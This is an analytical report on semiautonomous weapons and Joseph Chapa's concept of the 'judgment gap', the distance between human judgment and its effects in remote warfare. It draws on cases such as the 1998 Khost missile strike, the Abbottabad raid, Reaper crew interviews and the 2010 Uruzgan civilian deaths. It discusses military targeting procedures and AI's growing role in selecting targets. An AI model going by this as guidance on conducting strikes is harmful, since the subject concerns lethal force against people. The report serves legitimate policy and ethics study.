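# Semiautonomous Weapons and the Judgment Gap in Remote Warfare

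## Remote weapons, autonomy and the steps of a strike

A semiautonomous weapon performs part of an attack without human help, but its makers intend it to strike only targets that a person has selected. Some homing missiles of this kind have been in service for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) now lets software do more to find and identify targets, and the people who fire a weapon may be thousands of miles from where it lands. Much of the debate over these weapons is about where in an attack people still exercise judgment. The "judgment gap" is the distance between where a person exercises judgment and where the effects occur. In *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare* (2021), Joseph Chapa, a philosopher who flew Predator drones for the US Air Force, calls nearly the same distance "phronetic distance", after Aristotle's word for practical wisdom.

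*Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (Bode and Huelss, 2021) describes remote warfare, at its simplest, as a strategy of countering threats from a distance without sending large forces. It can include airstrikes in support of local allies and the hiring of private military companies, but drones are its most visible form. The US Air Force prefers to call a large drone a remotely piloted aircraft. A crew on the ground flies it over a data link, aims its weapons and releases them. The best-known examples are the Predator and the larger Reaper. Chapa cites a 2019 count of 36 countries with armed drones, but the count includes very different machines. A hobby quadcopter carrying a grenade may not show its operator enough of the ground to judge what is happening there. According to another study Chapa cites, only the United States, Britain and China flew armed drones abroad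 from their own territory as of 2017. Little is public about the Chinese programme, so most of what outsiders know about how such crews work comes from the American and British programmes.

### The six steps of a strike

During the war in Afghanistan, the crew of an MC-12 Liberty, an unarmed American surveillance plane with its pilots on board, filmed two people at a culvert under a road. Intelligence analysts and ground personnel watching the video reported that the two were planting a bomb, and others in the operation began to prepare an attack briefing for a second aircraft. The pilot, whom Chapa calls Captain Shaun, was not convinced, and he and his crew held up the process several times. When the two figures walked up to two adults, the difference in size made it plain that they were children. They had been pulling sticks out of the culvert to let the water flow, and nobody fired on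 them.

Captain Shaun's crew had stalled what the US military calls the kill chain. It has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These steps describe dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during an operation rather than those that planners listed beforehand.

To *find* is to notice that something may be a target. At the culvert, analysts and ground personnel did this from the plane's video. Analysts do the same in a Reaper mission, often from another site. To *fix* a target is to establish where it is and what it is. The people watching the culvert had the right location but mistook children for bombers. To *track* is to keep the target in view while others decide what to do. In a Reaper crew, this is the job of the sensor operator, who sits beside the pilot and steers the camera and the laser that guides some of the aircraft's weapons. Tracking produced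 the decisive evidence at the culvert, because viewers could not judge the children's height on the screen until adults stood next to them.

In the *target* step, people decide whether to attack and how. They choose a weapon, look for civilians and friendly troops nearby, check the rules of engagement and seek approval from a commander or an officer with delegated authority. When ground troops need the strike, a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) directs it. The JTAC, a specially trained service member usually posted with the ground unit, sends the aircrew a standard attack briefing called a "9-line" and then clears them to fire with the words "cleared hot". This clearance permits the crew to fire but doesn't require them to. A Reaper pilot told Chapa that crews may decline because the weapon is ultimately their responsibility.

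To *engage* is to carry out the attack. On a Reaper, the pilot releases the weapon. At the culvert, the crew of the other aircraft would have done so, relying on an identification made by people elsewhere. To *assess* is to establish what the weapon hit and whom it harmed, and decide whether to strike again. Different crews may handle different steps of the six, which affects who can stop a strike. When Captain Shaun later flew Reapers, he found it easier to interrupt the chain because he was in charge of the weapon as well as the camera.

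### What counts as autonomous

Software can take over parts of any of these steps. US policy classifies weapons by software's role in selecting and engaging targets. The definitions are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version.

An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross has a similar but more detailed definition, which Bode and Huelss quote. In it, selecting a target includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it, and attacking a target includes using force against it, damaging it or destroying it. Under this definition, a fully autonomous weapon can carry out the kill chain from *find* through *engage*.

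Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) defines this subset as weapons designed to let an operator override them, but which can select and engage targets without further input once activated. For example, a ship's defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot is still autonomous, even though the sailor watches it and can switch it off.

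A semiautonomous weapon, once activated, is intended for use only against "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This definition depends on what the weapon's designers and users intend it to do, whereas the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system can do.

That difference explains why the Department counts "fire and forget" missiles, and homing missiles that lock on after launch, as semiautonomous. Suppose a crew wants to sink a particular warship beyond the range of the missile's seeker, the sensor in its nose. They launch the missile toward the ship's expected position. Minutes later the seeker switches on and scans the water ahead, and the missile steers toward an object that matches what the seeker is built to look for. The crew selected the warship, and they timed and aimed the launch so that the seeker should find only that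 ship. If a ferry has meanwhile sailed into the seeker's field of view, the missile may home on the ferry. The missile is semiautonomous in either case, because the category depends on the crew's selection and not on what the missile hits. The phrase "specific target groups" widens the category further, since an operator can select a column of tanks and let the weapons determine which tank each one hits.

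Sources disagree on whether the Reaper is a semiautonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) gives remotely operated armed drones as an example of semiautonomous weapons. Chapa rejects the label for Predators and Reapers. He thinks it better fits a cruise missile, which flies a planned route to a designated target with no further control by the people who launched it. The directive partly supports both views. Its stated purpose covers autonomous and semiautonomous functions on armed platforms that people operate remotely, but the Department of Defense exempts munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones. The policy therefore does not cover a missile that follows a sensor operator's laser to the target, though it would cover software on the same aircraft that selected targets for its weapons. Chapa's view seems stronger, at least for laser-guided strikes, because the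 crew chooses the target and guides the weapon to it by hand.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Weapons with only semiautonomous modes need neither review. Both types must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

These definitions have been fairly stable. Human Rights Watch noted that the 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the same text defines an operator as a person, so the meaning did not change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons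 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. On September 16, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's policy. The 2023 definitions therefore appear to stand for now. They bind only the US military, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

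### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and campaigners often use a looser vocabulary. A human is *in the loop* if the system waits for a person to act before it uses force. A human is *on the loop* if the system proceeds by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. A human is *out of the loop* if nobody can intervene once the system is running. Semiautonomous weapons roughly match the first description, and operator-supervised weapons roughly match the second.

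In April 2026 the Joint Staff approved a revision of US targeting doctrine that uses this language to describe a change. The revision is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it. According to Bloomberg's report, which NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revision describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is compatible with the revision if the official was describing current practice and the move is still to come.

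The vocabulary is useful, but it does not specify which part of the process the loop contains. With the homing missile above, the crew are in the loop at launch and out of it when the seeker switches on. A person in the loop may also not know enough to object. In 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado jet after the system misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The Patriot was nearly autonomous at the time, but a human had to make the final decision to launch. Bode and Huelss argue that the operators were in the loop but lacked the information to doubt what the system showed them.

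### Weapons and decision-support systems

Military software can have serious consequences without firing a weapon. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves approval to a person, who may then send an ordinary bomb or an infantry unit. Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, discusses both a weapon and a decision-support system in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). The weapon is Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. It detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them. Winter treats it as an autonomous weapon, but automatic aiming alone would not make it one under the directive, which also requires that a system can select and engage targets by itself. The decision-support system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that connects operators with sensor feeds and algorithms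 across many kinds of operation.

The directive applies only to weapon systems. Suppose a program sifts surveillance data and proposes a building as a target, an officer approves it, and a pilot bombs it. The program has done most of the finding and fixing, yet the operation may involve no autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes to close this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. But there is no sharp line between software that sorts intelligence and software that picks targets, so a broad definition would bring a good deal of ordinary office work under weapons policy, while a narrow one would leave out the steps where the culvert strike nearly went wrong.

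### Three rules for the use of force

An attack has to satisfy three rules of conduct, whether people or machines perform its steps. *Discrimination*, which lawyers call distinction, requires attackers to direct force at combatants and military objects and never at civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Necessity*, as philosophers of war use the word, forbids harm that the attacker could avoid while still achieving the aim. International law has a similar requirement in its rules on precautions in attack, but lawyers use "military necessity" in a broader sense.

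An example shows how proportionality differs from necessity. A commander wants to destroy an ammunition depot and judges that its loss to the enemy would justify at most three civilian deaths. (The number is only illustrative, as the law sets none.) The staff expect one civilian to die under plan A, a night attack, and two under plan B, an attack at noon. Both plans would destroy the depot at the same risk to the attackers. Proportionality permits either plan, because both expected tolls are below three, but necessity requires plan A, because the additional death under plan B would gain nothing. If plan A put the aircrew in much greater danger, the choice would be harder, since the commander would have to weigh the crew's safety against a civilian's life.

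"Expected" here means an average over possible outcomes, so an even chance of killing four people or none counts as two deaths. The estimate is only as accurate as the identification it is based on. The mistake at the culvert was one of discrimination, which no calculation of acceptable harm could have corrected. An estimate can also go out of date while the weapon is in the air. If three more civilians walk into the depot after release, plan A's expected toll rises from one to four and exceeds the commander's limit. Whether anyone can still respond to the change depends on the weapon.

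## What the judgment gap is

If civilians walk into a target area after a weapon is released, a person can still respond with some weapons but not with others. *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare*, a 2021 chapter by Joseph Chapa, describes this difference using "phronetic distance", which it defines as "the relative distance between the battlefield and the point of application of human judgment". His 2022 book, *Is Remote Warfare Moral?*, renames the concept the judgment gap. Kuennen's (2023) review, also titled *Is Remote Warfare Moral?*, quotes the new definition, which measures from "the point of application of human judgment" to "the effects of that judgment". In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Is Remote Warfare Moral*, the political scientist Christine Sixta Rinehart cites page 140 of the book and gives the last words as "the effects of judgment". One of the reviewers presumably miscopied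 the sentence, but the two versions differ only in that Kuennen's makes it clearer that the effects come from the same judgment.

The change between 2021 and 2022 matters more. The older definition measures distance from the battlefield, while the newer one measures it from the effects. If someone sabotages a power station's computers from another continent, there may be no battlefield, but their distance from the effects can still be measured.

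In both versions, "distance" is partly figurative. Chapa places a person's judgment at the position from which they can observe and intervene in events. For Captain Shaun, flying above the culvert, that position was his aircraft, at 15,000 feet. A Reaper crew sits thousands of miles away, but Chapa argues that their judgment often operates from much closer to the target.

### Physical, psychological and phronetic distance

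Most of the ethical debate about drones concerns the physical distance between the crew and the target. A crew far from the enemy is in no danger, so political leaders risk little at home by sending a drone. Critics fear that leaders will therefore use force too readily, and in countries where they are not at war. These are objections to policy, and they would remain even if every crew judged every strike perfectly.

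Psychological distance describes how strongly violence affects the person who inflicts it, and it can be short even when physical distance is long. Rinehart notes that a drone pilot may be 8,000 miles from the target but only eighteen inches from its image on the screen. Chapa distinguishes psychological distance, which concerns the war's effect on the crew, from his own concept of phronetic distance, which concerns the crew's ability to influence the war. An analyst who watches a strike on live video but cannot stop it may be psychologically close to the event without having any influence over it.

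A landmine also shows that the judgment gap can be very wide even when the physical distance is small. The soldier who buries it stands on the spot where it will explode, but the explosion may come months later, when the soldier is gone and knows nothing about the person who steps on it.

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss also write about remote warfare in the volume that contains Chapa's chapter. According to the Centre for War Studies' *The Future of Remote Warfare?*, they argue that weapons with autonomous features increase physical, emotional and cognitive distance, and that the resulting problems are political, though people often propose technical solutions. Chapa's concept is more open to technical solutions, since a better camera or data link can shorten the distance he has in mind. But he also thinks that crews need permission to use their judgment, which better equipment can't give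 them.

### The longbow at Agincourt

Chapa's earliest example is the battle of Agincourt in 1415, where Henry V's archers shot from a distance at French knights they could see. They could not steer or recall an arrow after releasing it, but it landed within seconds. Ignoring air resistance, an arrow that leaves the bow at 50 metres a second and an angle of 45 degrees lands about 250 metres away after about seven seconds. A man on foot walks about ten metres in that time, so what the archer saw at release was still roughly true when the arrow landed. Chapa counts this as a marginal increase in phronetic distance.

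He thinks many later weapons followed the same pattern, with longer range leaving less opportunity to respond to events at the target. His modern example is an American attempt to kill Osama bin Laden.

### The 1998 strike near Khost

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The CIA then learned that the group's leaders were expected to meet at a camp near Khost, Afghanistan. On August 20, four US Navy ships in the Arabian Sea fired 66 Tomahawk cruise missiles at six sites there (Zenko, 2012, *Armed Drones and the Hunt for bin Laden*). The first missiles carried single warheads and were supposed to draw people outside. A second wave then scattered small bombs over them.

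Bin Laden was not there. In the account Chapa takes from the journalist Lawrence Wright, bin Laden asked his companions on the road whether they should go to Khost or Kabul, and they chose Kabul. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, the CIA's director concluded after a review that the missiles killed 20 to 30 people in the camps and probably missed bin Laden by a few hours. Another missile went astray and killed several people in a Pakistani village.

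The officer responsible for the launch was about 500 miles from the target. He could not see the camp, and nobody could tell him that bin Laden had changed his plans. Even if he had known, he could not have recalled or redirected a missile in flight.

Chapa does not mention that, according to the 9/11 Commission, National Security Council staff recommended the strike whether or not there was firm evidence that al-Qaeda's commanders were at the camps. A warning that bin Laden had gone to Kabul might therefore not have stopped it. But the strike's main purpose was still to kill him and his lieutenants, and the people who ordered it could not check, near the time of impact, whether it could succeed.

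### How long the missiles flew

Chapa gives the missiles' flight time as four to six hours, which cannot be right for a distance of 500 miles. A Tomahawk flies at about 550 miles an hour and would cover that distance in a little under an hour on a straight course. In four to six hours it would travel 2,200 to 3,300 miles, but Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk’s Chops* puts the range of the Block III Tomahawk, the version before the one introduced in 2004, at 750 nautical miles (about 860 miles).

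The figure probably refers to a longer process. Zenko also writes of "four to six hours", but he means the minimum time officials needed to analyse intelligence, obtain the president's authorisation, program the missiles and launch them. *The Military*, by the 9/11 Commission's staff, describes a similar interval that also includes the flight to the target. Officials worried that bin Laden would move "during these hours".

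At Khost the process took even longer. President Clinton gave final approval at 3 a.m., and the ships fired ten and a half hours later, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *US Strikes Back at Terrorists*. The flight took an hour, so the missiles exploded about eleven and a half hours after his approval. For most of that time someone could still have cancelled the strike, but no one could control the missiles during the last hour.

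The correction changes the explanation of what went wrong. If the missiles missed bin Laden by a few hours, he was already gone when the ships fired them, so a faster missile would not have killed him. The larger problem was that nobody could see who was in the camp. Chapa mentions this too, and his argument is stronger when it rests on the lack of information than on the flight time.

Officials confronted the same problem in December 1998, when intelligence placed bin Laden in a house in Kandahar. The gap was as wide as it had been in August, but this time they took account of it and decided against a missile strike. They doubted the source and feared killing or injuring perhaps 300 people, and a few hours had passed since anyone had last seen him. The 9/11 Commission reports that later intelligence appeared to show he had left before the missiles would have arrived.

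### A newer missile at the same range

The Block IV Tomahawk entered service in 2004 with a two-way satellite link. Operators can redirect it in flight to any of 15 preprogrammed targets or to new coordinates, according to *Tomahawk*, a page by NAVAIR, the US Navy command that manages the missile. The US Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021) adds that the missile can circle over a target area. Defense Industry Daily reports that planning a mission now takes one hour instead of 80, so officers can also choose the target later.

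A Block IV launched from 500 miles away can therefore leave a smaller judgment gap than the missiles of 1998 did from the same distance. How much smaller the gap is depends on what the operators learn during the flight. If the Navy had used Block IVs in August 1998, the ships' crews could have redirected them but would have had no new information to act on.

The gap also depends on whether the link works. Cronshaw (2024), in another review that shares the book's title, *Is Remote Warfare Moral?*, reports that Chapa expects a war against a well-equipped enemy to restrict the use of radio signals. If jamming cuts the link after launch, the people who fired a Block IV are in much the same position as the officer in 1998. The same would be true of a drone crew, who need radio signals both to see and to control the drone.

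### The raid on Abbottabad

In May 2011 President Obama sent special operations troops by helicopter to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, to capture or kill bin Laden. The first helicopter was supposed to hover while the troops slid down ropes. The team had practised inside a chain-link fence, but the real compound had solid walls, which changed the airflow, and the pilot had to make a forced landing. The second pilot saw this, could not tell whether the cause was a fault or enemy fire, and landed outside the walls. By then both pilots had departed from the plan and were responding to what they saw.

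Officials watching from Washington lost communications with the team for 20 to 25 minutes, more than half its time on the ground, and in that period the troops found and killed bin Laden. Chapa presents the killing as a decision the team made on the spot, which would make the judgment gap almost zero. He acknowledges in a note that this is disputed, since a special operations officer told *The New Yorker* that nobody had ever intended to take bin Laden alive. Chapa sets the dispute aside because he needs only the contrast with Khost.

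But the dispute matters for applying his concept, because a judgment gap belongs to a particular decision and a single operation involves many. If the officer is right, someone had decided to kill bin Laden before the helicopters took off, and the troops decided only how. The raid would then have had a tiny gap on where to land and a much larger one on whether to kill.

### The Reaper

The failure at Khost helped lead to the armed drone. According to Zenko, officials looking for a way to find and track bin Laden turned to the Predator, which made 15 test flights over Afghanistan before September 2001 and sent back live video. The Air Force fitted it with a Hellfire missile, originally a weapon for attack helicopters, and successfully tested the combination in February 2001. Because the drone carried both the camera and the missile, people could watch the target while deciding whether to fire.

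A Reaper crew may be 7,000 miles from the target, fourteen times as far as the ship's officer in 1998, but they can watch a building for hours and see a car arrive. They can also refuse to fire, as crews told Chapa they had done. Once fired, a Hellfire usually takes well under a minute to land. Small Wars Journal's *RPA Ethics*, which defends drones as safer than jets or cruise missiles, points out that a crew can divert a missile in flight if a civilian enters the blast area. With a laser-guided missile, the sensor operator does this by moving the laser to empty ground. Someone has to notice the civilian early enough for the missile to turn, so the crew can't do this in the last seconds.

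Chapa does not claim that the crew see as much as a soldier would. He quotes Stanley McChrystal, the retired general who commanded coalition forces in Afghanistan, warning that people who watch a flat screen think they know what is going on when they know only what they see in two dimensions. Chapa thinks the crew are better compared to the pilot of an ordinary aircraft than to the troops at Abbottabad. He claims that drones greatly increased the physical distance between crews and targets but, unlike the Tomahawk, reduced the phronetic distance.

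### Four measures of the gap

Chapa gives no scale for the judgment gap, but his cases suggest four things to measure: the time since the last judgment, what the person could see, how specifically someone chose the target, and the power to refuse or stop. This breakdown is this report's own analysis, not Chapa's.

| Case | Time from last judgment to effect | What the person could see | How specific the target was | Power to refuse or stop |
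|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow at Agincourt | Seconds | The enemy, directly | A body of soldiers | None after release |
| Tomahawk at Khost | About an hour from launch; eleven and a half from the president's approval | Nothing at the camp | Six sites and whoever was there | Cancellation before launch; none afterwards |
| Raid at Abbottabad | Moments, if the team decided on the spot | The people in the house | One man | Until each shot |
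| Reaper with a laser-guided missile | Usually under a minute | Live video from above | A person, vehicle or building | Refusal before release; diversion during part of the flight |

How much a delay matters depends on how quickly the target's situation changes. Suppose, for illustration, that a man on the run changes his location once every five hours on average, at random moments. The chance that he has moved *t* hours after someone last checked is 1 − e^(−*t*/5). That is about 0.04 per cent for an arrow's seven-second flight, 18 per cent for a missile's one-hour flight, and 90 per cent for the eleven and a half hours between Clinton's approval and the explosions. The same delay hardly affects the chance of hitting a bridge, because a bridge doesn't move, but a bus may have driven onto it in the meantime.

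A person can learn of such a change only if they can see the feature that matters. Live video may be enough to show that a truck has left a yard but not to tell a child from an adult.

A choice of target is more specific when it leaves less to chance or software. The planners at Khost aimed at a meeting of al-Qaeda's leaders but attacked everyone in the camp. The dead included Pakistani intelligence officers who, according to Zenko, were training militants to fight in Kashmir. A Reaper crew that aims at one car makes a much more specific choice, though it may still be wrong about who is inside.

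The power to refuse or stop depends on both technology and authority. A pilot may have a working abort procedure but serve under a commander who punishes anyone who uses it. Chapa connects this authority with "mission command", a practice in NATO armed forces in which commanders set the goal and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. He doubts that every country that acquires such drones will give its crews the same freedom.

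These measures cannot simply be added up, because some are useless without others. The officials in Washington who watched the Abbottabad raid could not have stopped the troops while communications were down, however good their earlier view had been. The operator of a Block IV Tomahawk can intervene if the link works, but cannot judge whether to do so if no information about the target arrives.

### Two meanings of the phrase

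The phrase "judgment gap" can also suggest a separation between the person who carries out an attack and the person or system that decides on it. Rinehart comes close to this meaning in The Strategy Bridge when she describes a gap "between the parties", just after discussing how a drone crew may disagree with the controller who clears them to fire. But the definition she quotes describes a gap between a judgment and its effects. It doesn't mention parties, and one person could be responsible for both the judgment and its effects.

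A hypothetical case shows how the two meanings differ. A colonel at headquarters watches live video from a small drone above a street. A man in a doorway raises a rocket launcher, and the colonel orders a gunner in a nearby armoured vehicle to fire. The gunner cannot see the street, but his gun is already aimed at the doorway, so he fires at once and the shell lands two seconds later. In Chapa's sense the gap is small, because the colonel judged one particular man from live video moments before the shell landed and could have withheld the order. But the gunner judged only whether to obey that order.

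If a program replaced the colonel, classifying people in the video and sending the order itself, the gunner would still be acting on a decision he had not made and could not check. But the gap in Chapa's sense would be very wide, because Chapa counts only human judgment. The last people to consider what makes someone a target would be those who wrote and approved the program's criteria, perhaps months earlier, without seeing the man in the doorway.

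An officer who selects a warehouse, plans the missile's route and launches it personally is not separated from the decision, but the missile may take an hour to hit.

The two gaps also have different remedies. A missile that can circle and receive new orders reduces the distance between judgment and effect. Someone in the gunner's position needs a view of the target, time to look at it and permission to refuse. Who is to blame for a wrongful death is a separate question, which may be hard to answer even where both gaps are small. From here on, this report uses "judgment gap" in Chapa's sense, the distance between human judgment and its effects.

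### Good judgment and near judgment

On the night of the Khost strike, two other American ships fired 13 Tomahawks at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan's capital, Khartoum. US intelligence officials believed the factory was making an ingredient of nerve gas with bin Laden's money. The missiles destroyed it and killed the night watchman. Zenko writes that bin Laden turned out to have no stake in the factory and that it had no connection with weapons of mass destruction. The 9/11 Commission, more cautiously, found that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment, which Clinton and several of his senior advisers continued to defend.

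The same president approved both attacks, which used the same kind of missile. If Zenko is right, however, the mistake in Khartoum had nothing to do with the judgment gap. The factory was where the planners expected it to be, and a camera above the roof could not have shown what it made. Live video and a means of diverting the missiles might still have saved the watchman.

The judgment gap measures where and when people apply their judgment, not how good that judgment is. An officer who glances at a screen and approves a strike five seconds before impact leaves a much shorter gap in time than a panel that studies the evidence for two days and approves a strike an hour before impact. Few people would prefer the officer's decision for that reason alone.

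Being near the target can make judgment worse. Leon Panetta, the CIA director in 2011, described the killing of bin Laden as "split-second action" at the end of a firefight. Kuennen reports that one of Chapa's arguments for drone crews is that people in less personal danger may find it easier to weigh a tactical situation against ethical norms and wider priorities. This could improve a crew's judgment even if they had a poor camera and a slow missile.

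The older name, "phronetic distance," obscures the difference between being in a position to use judgment and having good judgment. Chapa chose it partly because "judgment" has no convenient adjective, but for Aristotle *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, is a virtue that a person can have or lack. A reckless pilot and a wise one in the same seat, with the same video and the same authority, are at the same phronetic distance from the target. "Judgment gap" is a better name because a small gap doesn't suggest that the person at the controls is wise.

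The concept is still useful because some errors become visible only late. At the culvert, the crew could not have determined the children's height by deliberating earlier. They needed to be watching when the adults appeared. A small gap gives people a chance to correct such a mistake, but whether they do depends on their attention, training and character, and on how much time they have.

### What Chapa says about artificial intelligence

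Chapa's 2021 chapter ends with a short warning that armed forces may erode human judgment as they bring AI into targeting. He urges developers and commanders to ask where in the battlespace they should preserve that judgment, as well as which tasks they can automate. He returns to the subject in the last chapter of his book. Kuennen reports his claim there that AI-powered semiautonomous systems could widen judgment gaps, and quotes his description of a future war in which bomber crews launch AI-enabled cruise missiles from outside enemy airspace, while fighter pilots stay at a safe distance and send swarms of autonomous drones ahead to fight.

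Chapa's answer is largely moral education. He writes that people may mistakenly come to believe that machines can pursue the good on their behalf. Everyone from a private to the civilians who lead the armed forces will need "more training and preparation in ethics, not less". Rinehart asks in The Strategy Bridge what this training would look like.

Kuennen, an Air Force captain who teaches future officers, has a broader complaint. He finds the concept of the judgment gap well made and general enough to apply in other settings, but thinks the book focuses too narrowly on two decades of past drone operations. He calls the effect of AI an issue "begging to be explored in more detail" and would have liked to see how a cyber operator could deliberate as Chapa's drone crews do. The complaint is fair, because Chapa's evidence comes from crews who watched their targets and released the weapons themselves.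 A pilot who sends out a swarm may do neither, and ethics training cannot help that pilot judge a target he never sees. Cronshaw, an army chaplain, likewise treats AI-enabled weapons as a different category that needs fresh thinking.

Chapa has since written a good deal on the subject. He became the Department of the Air Force's first Chief Responsible AI Ethics Officer, and Air University Press' *Lt Col Joseph O. Chapa* lists among his works a 2024 article, "Please Stop Saying 'Human In-the-Loop'", and a 2026 book, *AI for the Rest of Us*. According to the publisher's description of the book, machine learning can produce overconfidence when people use it unwisely.

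Other writers doubt that AI changes much. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, places AI in a long line of weapons, from artillery to bombers and guided missiles, that have put more distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. It argues that AI speeds up this trend without changing its moral structure. Physical distance has grown roughly as the chapter describes, but the judgment gap has not followed it. The gap was wide for the Tomahawk at 500 miles and much smaller for the Reaper at 7,000. AI could widen it again without adding distance, as happened when a program replaced the colonel in a street close to the gun.

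A wider judgment gap does not necessarily mean more deaths. Suppose the missiles fired at Khost in 1998 had carried software that could recognise that no meeting was taking place and steer them into empty desert. The 20 to 30 people killed in the camps might have lived, but the gap would have been just as wide, because no person would have decided to divert the missiles. People who care only about the number of wrongful deaths would welcome such a missile if it worked, while those who think a person should answer for each killing would still want to know who had judged the camp a suitable target, and when.

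## How much judgment drone crews exercised

Chapa's claim that drone crews judge from close to the target depends partly on what crews do when told to fire. In March 2019 he interviewed 31 Reaper crew members and support staff at two US Air Force bases, Creech in Nevada and Shaw in South Carolina. He recorded more than eight hours of interviews, about 15 minutes per person. In a note to *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare*, he says he wanted first-hand perspectives and did not mean to draw qualitative or quantitative conclusions from them.

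Several crew members said they had "pushed back" against a JTAC, the controller who directs a strike for ground troops. Lieutenant Clifton, a Reaper pilot, remembered doing so three times. He thought all three strikes would have been legal but felt he lacked some details, and each time the controller agreed to hold off. Master Sergeant Sean, who trains sensor operators, said his crews had asked for a delay several times because they feared for civilians. They then hit the target on open ground without harming any.

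A pilot whom Chapa calls Captain Andy described a firefight between friendly troops and an enemy about 75 metres away. The troops' JTAC, confused and under fire, sent the drone crew an attack briefing. The sensor operator immediately felt that something was wrong, and the crew checked and found that the coordinates were those of the friendly troops. They told the JTAC that he had sent a briefing for an attack on himself, and pointed out the actual target.

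The philosopher Robert Sparrow predicted in 2013 that remote operators would be more likely to follow orders, and to wait for them, because they were in no danger. Clifton told Chapa that being out of danger helps crews stay calm and keep the whole situation in mind. Captain Andy's story supports Clifton, since the man under fire made the mistake and the people in Nevada or South Carolina caught it. Captain Andy concluded that a robot would have fired at the coordinates it received. That is less certain, because a program that knew where the friendly troops were could also have rejected those coordinates, though it would not have had the sensor operator's unease about the rest of the briefing.

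### Campo's 22 interventions

A larger set of interviews points to the same conclusion. Joseph Campo, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown F-16s, Predators and Reapers, studied how killing affects drone crews and summarised the results in *Distance in War* (2015). For the full study, he interviewed 113 pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons, for an average of 50 minutes each, and left out two who were sure they had never killed anyone. He took notes by hand because nearly all the squadrons restricted electronic devices.

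Campo asked some drone crew members whether they had ever almost fired but didn't. Twenty-two said they had been ordered to strike when something "did not feel right" about the situation, the target's identification or the surroundings. They took time to work out what was happening, then recommended or demanded a different course. All 22 believed that obeying at once would almost certainly have caused unintended casualties.

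Campo writes that these 22 were over a third of the people he asked, so he asked at most 65. Chapa instead compares them with all of Campo's "more than one hundred interviewees", which makes them about one in five and understates how common interventions were among those asked. Campo also interviewed only people who had killed, so his sample would have excluded a pilot who had stopped a doubtful strike but never killed anyone. In three of the squadrons he visited, between 42 and 64 per cent of the pilots had fired a weapon in combat.

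### Uruzgan, February 2010

On February 21, 2010, US special forces and Afghan soldiers were hunting insurgents around the village of Khod, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province. A Predator crew at Creech Air Force Base spotted three vehicles on a main road about seven miles from the troops, who thought they were a Taliban force trying to flank them. The ground commander ordered an airstrike and helicopters fired missiles at the convoy, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. The strike killed 23 civilians and wounded 12, including a woman and three children, according to *Drone crew from Creech Air Force Base blamed for Afghan civilian deaths*, an Associated Press report in the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

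The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructed the strike in a series of essays beginning with Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. The passengers came from poor villages in the neighbouring province and included students going back to university, men hoping for work in Iran, shopkeepers on their way to buy stock, and people travelling to see a doctor.

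The investigator, Major General Timothy McHale of the US Army, called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and concluded that the crew had ignored or played down information suggesting the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed the command posts in Afghanistan for failing to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. According to a summary published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, the commander had waited patiently for several hours but did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. In its own statement, the US Air Force (2010) spread the fault more widely, citing failures of communication and decision-making among ground units and operations centres as well as the drone crew.

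Chapa claims that one advantage of drones is that they can observe for a long time, which other aircraft could not do that night. A gunship had escorted the troops' helicopters to Khod. Gregory recounts in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* that at 5.31 a.m. its commander warned that he was running out of fuel and could stay for five more minutes at most unless he had a target to fire on. Yet the hours allowed for watching the convoy did not correct the mistake.

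At the culvert, the crew operating the camera flew above the target in an ordinary aircraft and doubted what others were telling them, while the crew operating the camera at Uruzgan encouraged the error. Neither crew was going to fire the weapon. The commander ordered the Uruzgan strike shortly before it happened, but he had to rely on what others told him about the video, so his view of the target was only as good as the crew's reports. A helicopter crew sent to attack would have had little chance to repeat hours of observation.

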